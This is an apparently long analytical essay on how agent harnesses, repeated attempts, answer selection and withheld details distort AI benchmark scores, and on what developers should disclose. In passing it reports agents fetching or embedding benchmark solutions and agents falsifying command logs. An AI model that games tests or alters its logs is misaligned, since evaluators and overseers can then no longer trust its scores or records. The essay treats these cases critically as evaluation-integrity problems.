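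OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the technical part of its argument has held up. ARC Prize ran its own tests in September and found a larger effect on a newer model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet had largely accepted the argument in July. He accepted general settings that every customer can use, but not harnesses custom-made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this tolerable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

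The Decoder's headline misleadingly compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. Sol's score comes from the public games with OpenAI's settings. Opus 5's is an official score, almost certainly from the semi-private games, since The Decoder describes it as four times the previous record, which fits Sol's semi-private 7.8%. Even in the official harness, Sol did noticeably better on the public games than on the semi-private ones, so part of its apparent lead may come from easier games.

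Chollet's distinction matters because a harness built around the games can raise the score much further. Zeng and colleagues built one called Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game and use it to plan its moves. With Schema, Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. The same model has now scored 13%, 38% and 95% on the same games. The last figure includes some selection, because Zeng and colleagues reran, at a higher effort, every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which can only raise the score. They state this rule, and without it a reader would take 95.35% for the result of a single pass.

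### The November scores

By November, other companies' models had also been tested in both harnesses. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% with an adapter, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led in the standard harness with 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, presumably with an adapter, since its scores for the other two models match their adapter runs.

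If so, the choice of harness changes which model ranks first. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness but trails it by about two with adapters. The spread among the three models also shrinks from 31 points to less than three, partly because no score can exceed 100%.

Using the standard harness for every model can lower one model's score more than another's, so it isn't a neutral choice. Moving to an adapter added about 48 points for Gemini 4 Argon, 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra and perhaps 17 for Fable 5.2. Scores on the standard harness depend partly on how well a model writes notes to itself. This skill is sometimes useful, but it is only part of what people mean when they ask which model reasons best.

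This case suggests that companies can explain their scores without revealing their secrets. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains in one sentence that the standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects, while the adapter preserves the reasoning state and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. That is enough for readers to understand why the scores differ and which score is closer to their own use. The reasoning stays hidden, even from ARC Prize, which calls it "opaque".

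However, OpenAI reported only the joint effect of its two settings on Sol's score, so a reader can't tell how much each contributes. The bottom row of the September table suggests that retained reasoning can't be the whole explanation. With effort set to none, Astra should have had little or no reasoning to retain, yet the adapter still raised its score by more than 60 points. Compaction, or some other difference in how the adapter keeps the conversation, must account for most of that gain. Four runs, one for each on/off combination of the settings, would separate the two effects without revealing anything more about the model.

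### Measuring the harness against the model

The ARC Prize results show that a harness can greatly affect a score, but ARC-AGI-3 is unusually sensitive to memory. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the harness matters more than the model on ordinary coding tasks. They ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They ran each of the nine combinations twice, with the same task order, a 50-step limit and the same time limit per step.

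The minimal harness (H₁) added every step to the conversation, passed on raw error messages and did not retry failed tools. The improved one (H₂) summarized older steps, retrieved the five most relevant, offered fewer tools and tried a failing tool up to three times. The full one (H₃) added a self-check at every step, a detector for repeated actions, output validation and rollback to an earlier state. The scores are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over the two runs.

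| Harness | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ (minimal) | 52.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 1.72 |
| H₂ (improved) | 56.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 1.17 |
| H₃ (full) | 65.5 | 63.5 | 60.5 | 4.22 |
| Variance across harnesses | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

Let B(M, H) be the score of model M in harness H. Zhang and colleagues define the harness variance of a model and the model variance of a harness as

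HV(M) = Var_H[B(M, H)] and MV(H) = Var_M[B(M, H)].

HV(M) is the variance of one model's scores across harnesses, and MV(H) is the variance of different models' scores in one harness. GLM-5.1 scored 52.5, 56.5 and 65.5 in the three harnesses, so its HV is 29.56 squared percentage points (the population variance, which divides by three). HV averages 18.48 over the three models, and MV averages 2.37 over the three harnesses. The paper's headline ratio of 7.8 is the first average divided by the second.

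Both averages include some interaction, meaning the extent to which a harness suits one model better than another. Zhang and colleagues also give an identity that splits the total variance into harness, model and interaction parts. Applying it to the table gives 16.7 for the harness, 0.6 for the model and 1.8 for the interaction. By this split, the harness accounts for 88% of the variance and the model for 3%, a ratio of about 30.

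The ratio of harness variance to model variance can jump from 7.8 to 30 with a change in how it is calculated because its denominator, the model variance, is close to zero. It is small because Zhang and colleagues picked models that were nearly tied on a public coding leaderboard, with scores of 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 20 points lower in every harness, the average harness variance would be the same, but the model variance would be about 104 and the ratio would fall below 0.2. Zhang and colleagues restrict their claim to comparable frontier models and say that 7.8 is not universal. Even so, an experimenter who chooses models that hardly differ is nearly guaranteed to find that the harness matters more than the model.

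The numerator has a similar weakness. H₁ lacks retries, summaries and checks that a company would probably include in a commercial agent. Without H₁, the average harness variance drops from 18.48 to 9.0, and the ratio drops to about 3.3 (4.5 with the usual correction for small samples). Three quarters of the remaining variance comes from GLM-5.1, which gained nine points between H₂ and H₃, while Kimi K2.6 gained only 1.5.

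Scores varied little by chance between runs. No two runs of the same combination differ by more than one point, even though the models choose their words partly at random. This suggests that most tasks were either well within a model's reach or well beyond it. If a model instead had the same 58% probability of solving every task, one run of 100 tasks would have a variance of about 24 squared points, and an average of two runs about 12. Noise that large would often make two runs of the same combination differ by five points or more, and would by itself produce a model variance of about 8, compared with the observed 2.37. Rerunning the same tasks can't measure the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, however, which is roughly three points for a gain of 8.5 points on 100 tasks.

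The ranking reversals should be discounted similarly. A different model ranks first in each harness: GPT-5.4 in H₁, Kimi K2.6 in H₂ and GLM-5.1 in H₃. Zhang and colleagues compare each pair of models across each pair of harnesses and find that the order reverses in six of the nine comparisons. Three of the six reversals depend on a half-point lead, which is within the difference between repeated runs. In the other three, the leads are at least two points in both harnesses.

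A narrower result still holds. With the tasks, limits and scoring held fixed, moving from the minimal to the full harness raised every model's score by between 8.5 and 13 points. The gain between the two more realistic harnesses was still 1.5 to 9 points, while the models differed by at most five points within either one. A published lead of three or four points is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another if their harnesses are unknown. A lead of 30 points on such tasks would be much harder to attribute to the harness, unless one harness was badly unsuited to the job.

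The experiment's logs help explain the gains. In H₁, agents often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of relevant information or broke something that had worked before. H₃'s checks caught failed edits and useless test commands before the agent submitted its answer. The full harness cost about $78 in total, compared with $71 for the minimal one, so higher spending alone doesn't explain the improvement.

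### Other comparisons of the same model

Other testers have found effects as large or larger. Zhang and colleagues collected several examples, including results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs many agents under common conditions. The project tested models in both SWE-agent, a programming harness, and its own general-purpose harness.

| Model | Benchmark | Lower score | Higher score |
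|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% (SEAL, a standardized harness) | 55.4% (Claude Code) |
| Grok 4 | SWE-bench Verified | 58.6% (SWE-agent) | 72–75% (xAI's own harness) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 34% (general-purpose) | 68% (SWE-agent) |
| GPT-5, medium effort | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 12% (general-purpose) | 46% (SWE-agent) |

The last two rows have the largest gaps but are probably the least informative about commercial systems. They compare a specialist harness with one not designed for the task, and the Mini version of the benchmark has only 50 tasks. The Grok 4 row is closer to what readers of a company's announcement face. xAI, its developer, reported a score of 75% using its own harness, about 15 points higher than the model scored in a public one. A reader who compared that 75% with another model's score in SWE-agent would have attributed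 the effect of xAI's harness to the model itself.

Epoch AI, which monitors benchmarks independently, found smaller effects on the full SWE-bench Verified. Zhang and colleagues report that changing the harness alone moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. These are maximums, and the examples in this section probably overstate the typical effect, because people write about a harness that adds 15 points more often than about one that adds nothing. Zhang and colleagues were also looking for evidence that harnesses matter. The agent of about 100 lines that scored at least 74% on the same benchmark shows that a model can sometimes do well with a very simple harness.

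On SWE-bench Pro, the six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in the SEAL harness, a range of 4.9 points. Switching Opus 4.5 from SEAL to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points. If the lowest-scoring of the six gained as much from the same switch, an undisclosed change of harness could move it past the highest SEAL score.

### The model or the product

Companies can argue that customers buy and use a model together with a harness, so the joint score is the one that matters, and only researchers need to separate the two. OpenAI defends its ARC-AGI-3 settings with a version of this argument. Zhang and colleagues agree that it describes products in use. They also say that when the harness is undisclosed, the only well-defined way to read a benchmark number is as a score for the whole agent.

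The reply is right about a system such as Tally, whose customers can't remove the vote among three runs or swap the model. The score that the model would get by itself matters to Tally's maker but is of no use to them. If Tally answers 71 of 100 questions correctly, customers can expect about the same accuracy on similar questions.

But the argument holds only if the company tested what it sells. OpenAI's launch post says the company ran its evaluations in a research environment or through its API, and that production ChatGPT may give slightly different output. In a clearer failure, reported by TNW drawing on Fortune, OpenAI edited the post after publication to raise Sol's score on a test of software exploits from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score used a level of reasoning effort that Sol's customers could not buy. OpenAI told Fortune it was considering whether to change the score back.

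Customers also buy different products under the name Astra. Someone who uses Astra in Codex gets retained reasoning and some way of carrying context through long sessions, so the adapter score is the better guide. A developer who runs Astra inside other software gets the model but has to supply the harness. TNW points out that the adapter relies on documented features any developer can switch on. But a developer whose software discards the reasoning may see performance closer to the standard score, and needs to know which settings produced the 99.9% to get the same benefit.

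The joint score of a model and a harness does not support claims about the model alone. When OpenAI put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, readers took the difference as progress from one model to the next, which joint scores cannot establish. Zhang and colleagues recommend either testing all the models in one harness or running every model in several harnesses and reporting how much the model and the harness each contribute. They also propose a standard card for describing the harness. ARC Prize takes a simpler approach and will publish the standard and adapter scores side by side. That suits both developers and ChatGPT users, provided that nobody compares one model's adapter score with another's standard score.

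## Which details a reader needs for which claim

Tally's maker could use its result to claim that Tally scored 71% on a named benchmark, that Tally beats a competitor's agent, that Tally's planner caused the high score, or that planners improve agents in general. Each claim is stronger than the one before, and readers need more facts to accept it.

| Claim | What readers need | What can stay private |
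|---|---|---|
| Tally scored 71% on this test | The test's version and scorer, the date, the build, the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among them, excluded runs, access to answers, human help | Code, prompt wording, search settings and usually the model's name |
| Tally beats system Y | The same facts about both systems, their time and cost, who ran Y and with what settings, the margin of error of the difference | The same details, for both systems |
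| Tally's planner caused the gain | What the planner does, the score with and without it, anything else that changed, the extra computing it used | Code and settings of the parts that stayed the same |
| Planners improve agents in general | A description that others can build from, the models and tests tried, how the authors chose them, the failures | Product code that the design does not depend on |

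A score claim describes one test run, so readers mainly need to know which run it was. The benchmark's name can be too vague to identify it without the version. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. After the auditors repaired them, scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents, while the ranking hardly changed. The version therefore matters a great deal to someone quoting a score, but less to someone comparing two agents tested on the same version. If Tally's maker claims that its 71% score on these 100 questions holds for similar questions in general, readers also need the margin of error, which is about nine points either way.

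A comparison between systems also depends on their budgets. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath et al., 2026) tested eleven agents on finding and repairing security flaws in real software. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67.1% of attempts at an average cost of $1.85 each, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 57.6% at $0.04, so one Opus attempt cost about as much as 46 DeepSeek attempts. When a lead is small, the choice of tasks can also change the ranking. Opus came first on the full set of 250 tasks, but Gemini 4 Argon came first on the 100 public ones, and Opus tied with Muse Wonder on the 150 private ones.

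Readers need more detail to compare two models than to compare two complete products. Zhang and colleagues point out that adding a single search tool to otherwise identical software reversed the ranking of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. To separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, they require at least two models, each tested in the same two harnesses, with the same task order, scoring script, API settings and stopping rules throughout.

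A claim that a component caused a gain needs a comparison in which only that component changes. The system doesn't have to outperform any other. Zhang and colleagues' full harness differed from the improved one in several ways, so its gain can be attributed only to the combined differences. Tally's maker would have the same problem if its planner ran on a stronger model than the rest of the system, or made extra model calls that could have helped without any planning. The maker can keep the remaining parts private as long as they were the same in both runs.

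To support a general claim, researchers have to vary whatever they generalize over. *ThunderSync* (2026), which presents a way to speed up agent training, averages scores over three training runs with different random seeds, noting that three test attempts by one trained model are not three independent training runs. A claim about planners in general would need tests with other models, other kinds of questions and preferably other builders. It would also need the most disclosure, because if outsiders build a planner from a thin description and it doesn't help, nobody can tell whether the idea failed or the description left something out. A maker that wants to keep the design secret can still make one of the weaker claims.

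### When a withheld detail is material

A withheld fact is a material detail if some plausible value of it would make the published claim false or misleading. To apply the test, an author writes down the claim as a reader would understand it, lists the plausible values of the withheld fact, and checks whether any of them would make the claim false or misleading. If any would, the author should disclose enough to rule those values out or make a narrower claim.

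The test uses plausible values because readers cannot see the actual one. Suppose Tally's maker ran the benchmark once but didn't report the number of runs, since one run seemed too ordinary to mention. Readers couldn't tell this apart from a company running the benchmark ten times and publishing the best result. Adding the words "one run" would make the difference clear without revealing anything sensitive.

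A value is plausible only if there is some reason to take it seriously, such as a similar case elsewhere or an obvious incentive, so a detail isn't material just because someone can imagine a damaging value for it. The author also only has to rule out the damaging values. For example, if readers might suspect that Tally's private prompt contains the answer key, the author can state that the prompt contains no text from the benchmark. This keeps the other 900 words private, although readers then have to trust the statement.

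Gertler and colleagues use "material" differently. They call a change during a run material when it alters any of their eight harness components, the model, or the ability to retain and reverse changes. This definition suits a log, because software can record such changes whatever anyone later claims, but it is a poor guide to what a paper must report. A corrected typo in a prompt would count, but the number of times someone ran the whole system would not, because it falls under none of the eight components.

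### The number of attempts

Readers need to know how many attempts a system made at each task to interpret its score. Suppose a system solves each task with probability 0.5 and makes four independent attempts. All four fail with probability 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.9375. If a selector that always recognizes a right answer chooses which attempt to submit, the system scores 93.75%. Its maker could therefore publish either 50% or 93.75% with the same model, prompt and tools.

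The calculation assumes that every task is equally hard, which makes 93.75% an upper limit. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, give the general result. Let θ be the probability of solving a particular task in one attempt, and s the average of θ over all tasks. The share of tasks solved at least once in n attempts is

1 − E[(1 − θ)ⁿ] ≤ 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ,

where E is the average over tasks. The two sides are equal only if θ is the same for every task. If the system always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, its average is still 50%, but four attempts also give 50%. If θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, four attempts give 80%.

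Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran every agent four times on every task, so their results show how far real agents fall below the limit. The last column shows the result of applying the formula for equally hard tasks to the measured single-attempt rate.

| Agent | One attempt | At least one success in four | If all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | 98.8% |
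| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | 96.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 54.7% | 71.2% | 95.8% |
| Hy4 Preview | 47.3% | 64.4% | 92.3% |

The actual gains are between about 9 and 17 points, far less than the formula suggests but enough to change a ranking. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trails GPT-6 Astra by 6.6 points with one attempt and leads it by 0.8 with four. Astra had little to gain from extra attempts because its results were more consistent. It passed all four attempts on 138 tasks and had mixed results on only 44, compared with 92 for DeepSeek.

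Even these gains depend on a perfect selector, which here was the benchmark's own verifier. Bay and Yearick observe that a few domains have a nearly perfect selector, such as a proof assistant for formal proofs, but that most deployed systems have to choose an answer without knowing which is right. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes an imperfect selector by how often it accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. Suppose those rates are 90% and 20%, and the system from the first example submits the first answer its selector accepts. Each attempt produces an accepted right answer with probability 0.45 and an accepted wrong one with probability 0.10. Four attempts then give a score of (0.45/0.55) × (1 − 0.45⁴), or about 78%, and more attempts can't raise it above 82%. Picking an answer at random would leave the score at 50%.

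"Best of four" is an incomplete disclosure because readers also need to know who or what chose the best answer. Customers get the published accuracy if the product chooses among its own attempts without seeing the answer key, as Tally does by taking a vote over three runs, but not if the maker grades all four answers against the key and counts the best one.

Authors also have to say which attempts count. In *ThunderSync*, a new attempt can replace an old one only after an infrastructure fault, and the agent's mistakes, refusals and exhausted budgets remain failures. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on diagnosing bugs in distributed systems, keeps the first three attempts that produced a valid diagnosis file and a completed score. Neither rule depends on whether the answer was right, but the two can produce very different scores. An agent that writes a valid file half the time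 and is right in 80% of those cases would score 80% if attempts without a valid file are skipped and 40% if they count as failures. *DistDebug-Bench* releases a list of the skipped attempts, so readers can see whether skipping them affects the results.

Readers need to know how many attempts a pass rate is based on when the claim is a narrow lead. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has 60 tasks and a public leaderboard on which each model attempts every task three times, so every pass rate should be a whole number of passes out of 180. The paper flags a rate that isn't, which means it is based on fewer attempts, but the leaderboard doesn't give the number. If 87 of 174 attempts passed, the rate would be 50%. Counting the six missing attempts as failures would lower it to 48.3%, enough to erase a one-point lead but not a ten-point one.

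### Models, prompts and tuned rules

Tally's maker may have promised its supplier not to name the model. It can still publish the score, provided that customers get the tested model. But without naming the model, it can't credit its harness with a lead over a competitor, because a stronger model would explain the lead equally well. Running both systems on the same model, even an unnamed one, would rule out that explanation. Gertler and colleagues ask for more, namely the identifier and version of the model used for each role in the harness.

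A single model name may refer to several versions of a model. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians posed ten research problems with unpublished solutions, in a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes trying them on a model that was still in training. It solved two problems early on and at least three more, in OpenAI's estimation, as training continued. The count of five therefore combines results from different versions, and the post gives no score for any single version. If OpenAI had not explained this, readers would naturally have credited one model with all five.

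To interpret a score or a comparison of products, readers usually need only a sentence on what the prompt contains, not its exact wording. The content can matter because worked examples copied from the test, or expert hints like those that helped ShinkaEvolve pack circles, would change what the score is evidence of. When authors credit the gain to the prompt itself, readers need its text or a very close paraphrase.

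Rules tuned to the benchmark are harder to judge because they may look general, like Tally's rule to trust audited tables over the chairman's letter. If the maker added that rule after studying failures on these 100 questions, the 71% probably overstates how Tally would do on new ones. Trying many rules and keeping the best has the same effect, even if nobody reads the questions. If 20 versions of Tally would each score 67% on an endless supply of questions, luck would spread their scores on a sample of 100 with a standard deviation of about 4.7 points, and the best of 20 independent results would average about 76%. The scores of versions tested on the same questions tend to be correlated, so the real inflation would be smaller, but readers can't estimate it without knowing how many versions the maker tried on the test. The maker can give that number without describing any of the versions.

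### Access to answers and human help

If a benchmark's answers are online, an agent with web access might find them instead of working them out. This has happened on Terminal-Bench. According to its *leaderboard integrity update*, an agent from ForgeCode begins each task by writing itself a file of instructions, and in several cases it downloaded the solution and put it in that file. The organizers changed the scores of those runs to zero. Readers therefore need to know about web access to judge nearly any claim about ability on a public test. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues avoided the problem by letting agents reach nothing except their own model. The maker of a product built to search the web can't do that, but can report which sites it blocked and how it looked for copied answers.

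Answers can also be inside the task itself. NIST, the US standards institute, describes a loophole in SWE-bench involving the version history of the software that agents had to repair. Disclosing that the agents had no web access would have been accurate but would not have alerted readers to this loophole. Public records of the runs let outsiders later assess how much it had affected the leaderboard.

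To judge whether a model can find proofs alone, readers need to know how people helped it. They don't need this to judge whether a particular proof is correct, since a mathematician can check the proof whoever wrote it. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. After feedback from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also passed work between the model and ChatGPT, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI's post gives neither the number of attempts nor the problems on which people chose among them, so readers can't estimate how often one unaided attempt would succeed. The selection was also imperfect, since OpenAI at first thought its proof of problem 2 was probably right and later concluded that it was wrong.

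*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google together solved as many as eight of the ten First Proof problems at least partially, while people using public models managed three. Without further disclosure, outsiders could not tell whether the companies had better models, better harnesses or undisclosed help from mathematicians. Each explanation would lead to a different conclusion about what an ordinary customer could soon do.

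### The seven layers of the harness card

Most details of a harness can be described at two levels. A functional disclosure states what a part does, such as "retries failed tool calls up to three times", and an implementation disclosure states how the part does it. Creel draws a similar distinction in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. Functional transparency means knowing the algorithm a program follows, structural transparency means knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency means knowing how the program ran on a particular occasion, including its hardware and data. Creel writes about scientific software that even expert users struggle to understand, not corporate secrecy, but the terms fit closed products well.

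Zhang and colleagues propose a harness card with seven layers and a minimum set of facts for each. The table contrasts the two levels of disclosure for each layer. Its implementation column draws mainly on the settings they published for the full harness in their experiment.

| Layer | Functional disclosure | Implementation behind it | Where the functional version is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
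| Execution | Works in an isolated environment with step and time limits | Docker container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step | Any comparison, since the limits can decide who wins |
| Tools | Offers only tools relevant to the task | Tool names, input formats, selection rules | When a tool could reach the answers |
| Context | Summarizes older steps and retrieves relevant ones | 32,000-token cap, five best keyword matches | When memory carries over from one task to the next |
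| Scheduling | Retries failed tool calls up to three times | List of retryable errors, growing delays, rollback by up to three checkpoints | When "failed" could include a wrong answer |
| Observability | Logs every step | Log format, storage, ten saved checkpoints | When the agent can alter the log |
| Verification | Checks the answer before submitting it | The checker's prompt, validation rules and thresholds | When the check uses the benchmark's key or hidden tests |
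| Governance | Uses approved tools and asks a person before risky actions | The list of permissions and the approval rules | Any claim about safety or autonomy |

The exact numbers for execution settings are easy to disclose and can matter a great deal. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that moving an OpenAI model from the Codex harness to one called Terminus 2 lowered its accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by up to 29.9 points. Allowing a larger budget for each task closed the gap. Terminus 2 had mainly made the model slower, but a reader who knew only that both harnesses had "a time limit" would have concluded that it made the model less capable.

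A reassuring label in a tool's description can hide a consequential choice. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) give an example from Meta's personal agent, Muse, based on files that a third party posted online. Muse's software tells the agent that certain web addresses are on a "safety blocklist", including those of The New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press. A company could truthfully report that its agent "blocks unsafe sites" and still mislead readers about why it did badly on questions about the news.

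Readers need details of context and scheduling to know where one attempt ends. An agent that keeps notes from earlier tasks may do better on later ones, so its score can depend on the order of the tasks. The same functional description could cover both a retry after a dropped network connection, which gives the agent no new information about the task, and a retry after the benchmark's tests reject its answer, which gives it another attempt with feedback. Zhang and colleagues remove this ambiguity, without disclosing anything harmful, by listing the retryable errors: timeouts, rate limits, temporary network faults and malformed output.

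The most important detail about a verification step is what information the checker can access. "Tests its patch before submitting" describes good practice if the agent writes the tests itself or finds them in the project, but cheating if it has the benchmark's hidden tests. To interpret a score, readers don't need the checker's prompt once they know the checker had no access to the answer key, but someone rebuilding the harness does need it. Even Zhang and colleagues' full 25-row specification describes the self-check only as lightweight and performed at each step.

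Logs can settle questions about the other layers only if they are accurate. Gertler and colleagues describe an investigation of OpenAI's internal security tests from July 2026, in which agents had shared techniques for making the recorded commands differ from the ones they ran. The investigators found false entries, all small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A useful disclosure should therefore include whether the agent could affect what was logged.

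Governance is mostly irrelevant to Tally's 71% score, but it can be decisive for a safety result. Gertler and colleagues cite a preliminary OpenAI experiment in which a production harness and system prompt could reduce the measured tendency to attack systems outside the test by more than 100-fold, compared with the research setup. They also distinguish permissions from sandboxing, which limits what a program can reach. An agent can delete important files inside its sandbox, so a buyer who reads "runs in a secure environment" still doesn't know whether the agent needs approval before deleting them.

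The card describes one run of a harness and omits some details that readers need to interpret a score. It has no field for the number of complete attempts per task or for how often the developer tuned the harness on the test. It covers where a person has to approve an action, but not whether a person chose among the finished answers. Authors who fill in all seven layers still have to add these details.

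A functional disclosure also has to be true of the whole system, which is difficult when the software has accumulated patches. Creel argues that kludges, local fixes that make a program work but have no basis in its design, can change the algorithm while the description stays the same. For example, Tally's maker might describe a planner that splits every question, having forgotten a patch that sends all questions about leases straight to a single reader.

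### Assurances about properties

An assurance states a property of the system without disclosing the part that has it; a common one is "no task-specific rules." If that is true, the developer did not write instructions for particular test items, so the score is better evidence of how the system will perform on new tasks. The assurance rules out many possibilities that would undermine the score, and it reveals nothing to competitors.

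Readers can't inspect a proprietary system to check a developer's assurance that it contains no stored benchmark answers, and the developer gains if they believe the assurance. Scores alone won't expose a false one, since an agent with stored answers and a very good agent may both score 95%. Terminal-Bench's organizers found encrypted solutions inside the program file of OB-1, an agent from the company OpenBlock. They removed the agent from the leaderboard, and the company apologized.

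Developers may also give a false assurance in good faith. Another agent, Pilot from QuantFlow, uploaded each task's folder of tests as part of its setup. QuantFlow said this was an accident of how it had adapted its own software for the submission, and the organizers invited it to resubmit. An engineer who knew only the agent's code might have sincerely denied that it had any information about the tasks. ForgeCode's agent fetched the solutions while it was running, so someone could have read the whole program beforehand, found no task-specific rules, and still been wrong about what the agent used.

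The phrase is also vague. It leaves open whether a general rule counts if the developer wrote it after reading the test questions, and whether "rules" includes stored memories and worked examples. Tally's maker could say something more exact: "We fixed the prompts before we saw the 100 questions, no prompt or stored file contains text from them, and the agent had no web access during the test." Each part of that statement is specific enough that an outsider with the right access could disprove it if it were false. Google's assurance that its First Proof entry involved "absolutely no human intervention" is fairly specific too, but for the second round the organizers decided not to rely on such statements and insisted on running any non-public model themselves.

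### Published code with missing settings

A developer could avoid many of these difficulties by publishing its code, but code alone may not reveal what a system does. The social network X has released much of the software that chooses posts for users' "For You" feeds, about 615,000 lines. In November 2026 Bekavac and Mayer published an audit of the September 2025 version. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to its source. In 13 places they could trace no further because the running code needs a model, service, list or setting that the release does not contain.

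X's published ranking code lets a reader learn which reactions X predicts but not which of them it rewards, because a few numbers are missing. For each post, a model predicts the probabilities that the user will like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. The code includes 30 weights, but all of them default to zero, which would give every post a score of zero. The real weights are in a configuration outside the release.

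The release also omits the production settings for the switches that turn whole components on or off. One such component uses Grok, the language model of X's sister company xAI, which can label posts as spam, violent or low quality. Filters can then remove posts labelled as spam or violent. The released code includes these filters, which are off by default, but it doesn't include Grok's prompts or define what counts as spam.

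Bekavac and Mayer sort components into four classes. A fully inspectable component has public logic and settings. A parameter-dependent one has public logic but missing settings. With an interface-only component, readers can see the call to an outside service but not what the service does. An opaque component appears only as a name. An agent's code would also contain a mix of these classes. If Tally's maker published its software, the retry loop might read its limit from a private configuration file, which would make the loop parameter-dependent. Every call to a rented model would be interface-only.

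Published code can also mislead by including parts that are no longer used. The 2023 release multiplied the scores of posts from accounts with a paid checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. By 2025 those boosts had either disappeared or remained only in code that no longer ran. Bekavac and Mayer also found 36 references to settings in old code that the new feed never runs. Someone who searched the release without checking which parts were in use could have reported a feature that X had already dropped.

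The audit examined the code without running it, so it cannot establish what X's servers were doing. It also does not cover the rewritten version that X published in January 2026. Bekavac and Mayer note that outsiders cannot confirm that published code is the code a company runs.

They recommend publishing the production settings, marking which code is in use and updating releases when the live product changes. For a benchmark result, this means publishing, or at least keeping, the exact configuration from the day of the test, including any values the software fetched from elsewhere. The outputs need saving too. For example, X stores Grok's label for each post, and an auditor who reran the model, even with the original prompt and weights, might get a different label.

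## How recent papers state what they withhold

Bekavac and Mayer had to trace the code to learn what X had left out of its release. Authors can spare readers this work by including a disclosure statement, a passage on what they withhold and why. Six papers from 2026 contain one, and some of these statements are much more helpful than others.

The SAP study by Dhanyamraju and colleagues compares two ways of coordinating up to 200 specialist agents. One system plans all the steps in advance, and the other, ReAct, chooses each step after seeing the last result. *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* (Torres and Mills, 2026) presents a commercial agent from the company Permute for questions whose evidence lies in several databases. *Production-Grade AI Coding System for Client-Side Development* (Wang, Guo and Wang, 2026) describes a system built at the Chinese social-media company Xiaohongshu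 that turns screen designs and written product requirements into code for a mobile app. *Training-Free Agentic Computer Vision for Structural Component Detection* (Talebi-Kalaleh and Mei, 2026) presents a system for engineers, developed at the University of Alberta. It converts framing plans, the drawings that show a floor's beams and columns, into draft models for structural analysis. Wei and Shu offer a theory of distillation resistance rather than a system. In *Split the Labor*, Wu (2026), who works at the software company Atlassian, describes a running system that reads a case's records and identifies why the case ended as it did.

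| Paper | Published | Withheld | Stated reason | What readers can assess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhanyamraju and colleagues | Prompts, scenario format and examples, agent catalogue, metrics | User stories, workflow specifications, the simulated agents' answer files, code | Release could reveal proprietary product information | The test's design and, with a similar test, the main comparisons |
| Torres and Mills | Equations, training objective, test protocol, costs | Code, hyperparameters, the method of weighing evidence | The system is proprietary | The overall score |
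| Wang and colleagues | Pipeline, component categories, fine-tuning settings, metrics | Code, training data, test cases | Confidentiality, sensitive product information | Whether fine-tuning helps, using other data |
| Talebi-Kalaleh and Mei | Rules, thresholds, abridged prompts, results per drawing; 100 drawings with answers on acceptance | Full prompts, raw model messages, code, drawing generator | Security and third-party services; none for the code or generator | The reported totals |
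| Wei and Shu | Definitions, outline of a training objective, four hypotheses | Eight classes of detail, including uncleared results | Release would turn a theory into a blueprint | Whether the theory is coherent |
| Wu | Decision rule, decoding settings, metrics, sample sizes | Case records; for now also prompts, data split and random seeds | The records are proprietary; none for the rest | The mathematical argument and the limits of the test |

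### What a replicator can do

SAP kept its test private but published its prompts, so outsiders can rebuild its orchestrators and run them on their own test. Permute evaluated its private system on a public test, the Data Agent Benchmark. Outsiders can run other systems on the same questions, but they cannot run Permute's.

Dhanyamraju and colleagues aim for "structural and methodological" reproducibility, which allows independent replication of SAP's work but not exact reproduction. They explain that a replicator would assemble agent catalogues at the same three sizes, write scenarios in the published format, and program mock agents, which are simulated specialists that release information only when a request identifies the right machine, order or customer. The replicator would then score the results using the printed judge prompt and metrics.

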